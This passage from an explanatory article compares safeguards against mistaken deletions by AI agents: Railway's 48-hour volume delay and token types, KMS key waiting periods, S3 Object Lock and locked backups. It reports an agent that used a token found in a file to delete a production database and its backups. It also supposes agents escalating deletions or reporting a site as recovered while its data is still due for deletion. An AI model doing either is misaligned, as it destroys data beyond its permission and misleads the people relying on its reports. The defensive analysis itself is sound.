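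A token that covered only domains would have prevented the deletion. Railway's project tokens can be limited to a single environment, so Crane wasn't quite right to write that tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway should have refused a request to delete production data with a token for staging. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice between token types clear and led users to the broadest one.

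But a staging token might not have done the job Crane created the token for. If the domains belonged to live services, the token had to work in production, and none of Railway's three token types allows domain changes without also allowing volume deletion.

With a 48-hour delay before the deletion became permanent, the database would still have gone offline and PocketOS's customers would have noticed. But Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, so he would have had almost two days left to undo the deletion. His customers would have had a short outage instead of a weekend without three months of records.

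The accident of 13 April makes a stronger case for a delay. antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and was entitled to, but picked the wrong one of two. Any token suited to that job would have allowed the mistake. A delay also protects against mistakes with things an agent is supposed to change, whereas narrow tokens only keep it away from things it has no reason to touch.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and no token stays on disk. He claims the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". As with AWS's MCP servers, that isn't true if the agent also has a shell. PocketOS's agent, for example, used a token it had found in a file.

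### How soft delete works

A service with soft delete splits one deletion into two events:

1. A caller asks for the deletion. The service records a date on which it will destroy the resource and stops the resource from working normally.
2. The service notifies someone, usually the owner or an administrator.
3. Until that date, an authorised person can cancel. The service then removes the date and returns the resource to use.
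4. If nobody cancels, the service destroys the data once the date has passed.

Services differ in what they hide after a deletion and whom they notify. On Railway, a deleted volume still appears in the command-line tool's list, but users can't browse its files, and attaching it to a service or detaching it doesn't work properly. Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace administrators, so a developer who isn't an administrator may have to find one if an agent deletes the wrong volume.

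If the agent could skip the delay by sending a second request, the delay would offer no more protection than a deletion-protection flag that the agent can turn off. Railway's automated support told one user, alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the 48 hours.

The delay starts only when someone deletes the volume. If an agent connects to the database and drops the "orders" table, the volume stays in place, so Railway has no deleted volume to restore. For that case, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends point-in-time recovery, which continuously records changes and can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. Railway creates the rebuilt database next to the original, so the shop could copy the missing table back. But the shop has to turn the feature on beforehand, because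 the feature can't rebuild the database as it was before the first saved copy.

### Somebody has to notice in time

Soft delete saves the data only if:

time to notice + time to restore < length of the delay

People notice quickly when a live database disappears. An archive is different. Suppose the shop keeps old invoices in a separate volume, and its accountant opens them at regular intervals. If an agent deletes the volume at a random moment, and nobody reads the notification, the chance that she opens it before the data is gone is:

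chance = delay ÷ time between uses, up to a maximum of 100%

| How often someone uses the data | 48 hours | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 7% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 2% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Every 365 days | 1% | 2% | 8% | 25% |

These figures don't include the time she needs to restore the volume. Based on them, 48 hours seems suitable for a production database but far too short for an archive, whose recovery depends almost entirely on someone reading the email.

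People who know about a scheduled deletion can still miss the deadline. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho had taken a few months off from small projects and forgot when Railway would delete two volumes. A reply a day later said the date was "a hard cutoff" and the data was gone.

Noticing a mistaken deletion in time doesn't help if the person then tries to undo it the wrong way. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a user who realised that a deleted volume was still in use and reattached it to a service, instead of using the emailed link to restore it. The command reported success, but the files stayed inaccessible and the user lost the data, which was only for development.

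Reattaching a volume can also look like a complete recovery when the volume is still scheduled for deletion. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service, created a new one and attached the old volume to it. The website was online again, but Railway was still going to destroy the volume on 12 August unless an administrator used the link. An agent asked to "get the site back up" might do the same and report that it had finished.

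### Mistaking a pending deletion for a failed one

A delay can also confuse someone who wants to delete something. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service, which left its volume behind. The dashboard shows volumes on the card of the service they belong to, so this one didn't appear, and meirelon deleted it from the command line. The command reported success, but the volume stayed in the list.

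meirelon tried again through the API, which also reported success, and then attached the volume to a new service and deleted it from there. Two further attempts involved deleting that service, once from the command line and once from the dashboard. The volume survived all of this, and meirelon reported a bug. Railway's automated support explained that the volume was already in its 48-hour delay and that an email with a restoration link had gone out.

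meirelon accepted the explanation and proposed a better message, "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the investigation at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

alfer-svg did much the same in August 2026. One of the attempts went through Railway's dashboard agent and a dialog that required the volume's name. Typing the name confirmed a deletion that may already have been under way.

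Neither user lost anything, but an agent in the same position could. If it believes a deletion has failed, it may try something more drastic, such as deleting the service or the whole project. It may also delete the wrong volume if another has a similar name. The user alfer-svg wanted to remove "postgres-volume-R-MM" and had to warn Railway not to touch "postgres-volume", which held live data.

Delayed deletion protects data better when the status wording is clear. The user who lost development data posted a list of volumes that included a "Deletes on" date but gave the volume's status as "Ready". A status of "Pending deletion" would be harder for a person or an agent to misread.

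### Waiting periods for encryption keys

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) stores encryption keys. If a customer encrypts its backups with one key and loses that key, nobody can read the backups even though the files still exist. AWS therefore requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. The default is 30 days, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer than requested.

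The caller can choose a shorter waiting period within that range but can't skip the wait. An administrator can set a higher minimum with the policy condition `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays`. The shop could require 30 days, so an agent clearing out old keys couldn't choose seven. Scheduling a deletion requires the permission `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion`, according to AWS's *KMS / Client / schedule_key_deletion*, and a separate operation cancels the deletion.

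KMS disables the key for encryption and decryption as soon as the waiting period starts. Programs that still need it begin to fail, which helps someone notice while they can still cancel. If the shop needs the key only to restore a yearly backup, nothing may fail until it's too late to cancel. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a console warning, shown before the waiting period starts, that lists when each selected key was last used and how many were used recently. An agent working from the command line doesn't see this warning, just as it doesn't see RDS's "delete me" prompt.

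CloudTrail records both the scheduling and the final deletion. An alert on the scheduling would give the shop at least a week to react. But when someone turns off RDS deletion protection, an alert may come only seconds before the deletion. If that change took 24 hours to take effect, the shop would have time to reverse it.

### Locks on stored files and backups

S3's Object Lock blocks attempts to delete or overwrite a particular version of a file until its retention period ends. Its two modes differ in who can bypass the lock.

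In governance mode, users with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can still delete the file or change the lock. It is easier to use this permission by accident in the S3 console than on the command line. On the command line, the caller has to add an option to request the bypass, but the console includes it in deletion requests by default, according to AWS. A developer with this permission, or an agent controlling her browser, could therefore delete a locked file from the console without asking to override the lock.

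In compliance mode, AWS doesn't let any user delete the file, including the root user, who owns the account. Nobody can shorten the retention period or switch to governance mode, although users with permission to set a retention period can extend it. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first.

Some vendors apply the same kind of lock to backups. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes backups that no user, role or agent, not even the account administrator, can change or delete. Snowflake argues that ordinary backups in the same account, under the same roles, are a poor last resort because an agent with broad access may be able to delete them too. The article promotes Snowflake's own product, but PocketOS's loss supports the argument, since one request removed the database and apparently its backups.

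A locked backup doesn't stop an agent from deleting the live database. If that happened, the shop could restore the backup but would lose any orders placed since it was made.

Railway's backup guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It recommends a scheduled job that exports the database and stores the copy either in a Railway storage bucket or outside Railway. Storage outside Railway is safer against an agent with a Railway account token, because the token doesn't give access to it.

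GitHub can restore only some deleted repositories, and only within 90 days. Deleting a repository also permanently deletes its team permissions, so these have to be granted again after a restoration.

The table compares these guards by what could remove their protection early:

| Guard | Period | What can override or shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Railway volume deletion | 48 hours | Nothing, according to Railway's support |
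| KMS key deletion | 7 to 30 days | The caller can choose 7 days unless a policy sets a higher minimum |
| Object Lock, governance mode | Chosen by the customer | `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | Chosen by the customer | No user's permission |
| Snowflake's locked backups | Chosen by the customer | No user's permission, according to Snowflake |
| GitHub repository restoration | 90 days for some repositories | GitHub's deletion instructions list nothing |

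### What delays and locks cost

Data awaiting deletion takes up space, though often very little. For example, meirelon's leftover volume held about 116 MB and cost roughly $0.02 a month.

Delayed deletion can be a bigger nuisance when there are limits on the number or size of volumes. A Railway user called ddsna hit a limit of 10 volumes because deleted ones still counted for 48 hours. The user found a button to restore them but none to confirm the deletion. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan had deleted a service and couldn't deploy a new copy because the old volume was still using up the plan's allowance. The user was told that users can't force the deletion.

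A "delete now" button would have solved both problems, but an agent with the user's credential could have pressed it too. It would be safer to let an administrator end the delay with a code from a phone. Railway could also stop counting pending volumes towards a customer's limits, which would remove most reasons to hurry a deletion, though Railway would use more storage.

Locks can also make a different mistake permanent. Suppose the developer asks an agent to protect the shop's records, and it puts 5,000 GB of debug logs under compliance mode for 10 years. At an assumed price of $0.02 per GB a month, the shop would owe:

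5,000 GB × $0.02 × 120 months = $12,000

Nobody at the shop could shorten the period. Setting a retention period requires the `s3:PutObjectRetention` permission, which an agent that only reads and writes files doesn't need.

Privacy law can also conflict with a lock. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some cases require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. A 48-hour wait is unlikely to matter much, but the conflict is serious if a customer's address is in a file that the shop has locked for seven years. The shop can avoid this problem by keeping lock periods short or leaving personal data out of locked files.

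Another approach is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. The locked file remains, but nobody can read that customer's part of it. If the key is in KMS, it stops working as soon as its deletion is scheduled, and AWS destroys it after at least seven days. The shop would need legal advice on whether this counts as erasure. It would also have to guard the keys as carefully as the data, because an agent that deleted the wrong key could leave the shop unable to read records the lock was meant to preserve.
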